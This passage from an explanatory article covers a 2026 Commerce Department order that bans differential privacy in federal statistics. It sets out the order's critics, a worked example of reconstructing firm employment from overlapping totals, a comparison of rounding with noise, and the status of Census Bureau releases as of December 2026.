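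Opposition to the 2020 method had come mainly from data users, many of whom feared that the redistricting tables would be unusable, and from Republican officials in Alabama, who sued to block the method but later dropped the case. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, now President Trump's deputy chief of staff for policy, also sued over the method. According to Connecticut Public, the group wanted new census results, although the state populations it challenged contained no noise.

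Critics also see a political motive in the order. *An American privacy emergency*, a July 2026 statement by Dwork, Abowd and five other researchers, links the order to the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 and the Center for Renewing America. It quotes the center's complaint that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asks about citizenship. The order does not mention citizenship, and federal law already forbids the Bureau from publishing data that identify a person's answers.

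### Would coarsening protect people?

Dwork and the other signatories argue that coarse tables can reveal exact records when someone combines them. In their example, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. An agency publishes no figure for any single company, only the following totals. (The numbers are added here for illustration.)

| Published total | Employees |
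|---|---|
| Both companies in North Bend | 50 |
| Both companies in South Bend | 40 |
| Both breweries | 65 |
| The two publicly owned companies (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 55 |

Adding the last two totals counts North Bend's brewery twice and both South Bend companies once. Subtracting the South Bend total leaves 80, so the North Bend brewery has 40 employees. Subtraction then gives the other three companies' figures.

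Noise would prevent this exact calculation, but so would rounding, which the order allows. If the agency rounded every total to the nearest 10, the same calculation would give 45, and the true number could be anywhere from about 38 to 52. The example therefore shows that grouping alone is unsafe, but it doesn't show that every permitted method fails. Rounding, however, puts no general limit on what people can learn. Each additional overlapping table can narrow the range further, and the agency has no rule comparable to composition for deciding when to stop publishing them.

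Rounding also isn't necessarily more accurate than adding noise. Rounding a count to the nearest 10 causes a typical error of about 2.9, while Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 causes a typical error of 2.8 and comes with a privacy guarantee. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), by the Association of Public Data Users, argues more generally that modern methods often give more accurate results than rounding. If the department wanted more accurate statistics, it could have told the agencies to use a higher ε instead of banning the method.

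Desfontaines expects future releases to be either much less useful or very unsafe. He also thinks differential privacy attracted anger partly because its errors were disclosed. Swapping had distorted earlier censuses too, but users could ignore distortions they could not measure.

Small places are likely to lose the most detail. APDU points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, and that school planners may get five- or ten-year age groups instead of single years of age. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

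### The position in December 2026

Statistics that the agencies published before the order, including the 2020 census tables, remain available and unchanged. Census Bureau leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any products. Most economic indicators already relied on suppression, so the order hardly affects them. Some products will keep using noise for now because about a dozen states require it in their agreements to share employment data with the Bureau.

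BEA applied the order within a week, using grouping and rounding instead of noise in its June 10 figures on new foreign direct investment. The order also delayed the American Community Survey, which provides annual local figures on income, housing and other subjects. On August 4 the Census Bureau said the release date for the survey's one-year estimates was undecided while it looked for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, protested to the Commerce Secretary a month later. The Bureau then scheduled the release for October 29. Under the Census Bureau notice, an area still needs at least 65,000 residents to appear in the main tables.

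The five-year estimates are a harder test because they cover much smaller places. On December 4 the Census Bureau said it was working to release them in January 2027. It plans to phase in the new methods and, in 2029, publish the first five-year file that fully complies with the order.

The Bureau plans to release trial tables for the 2030 census in the second half of 2027 and make decisions in 2028, after public comment. A new administration could revoke the order before the count, but by then the Bureau would have done much of the preparation under the ban.
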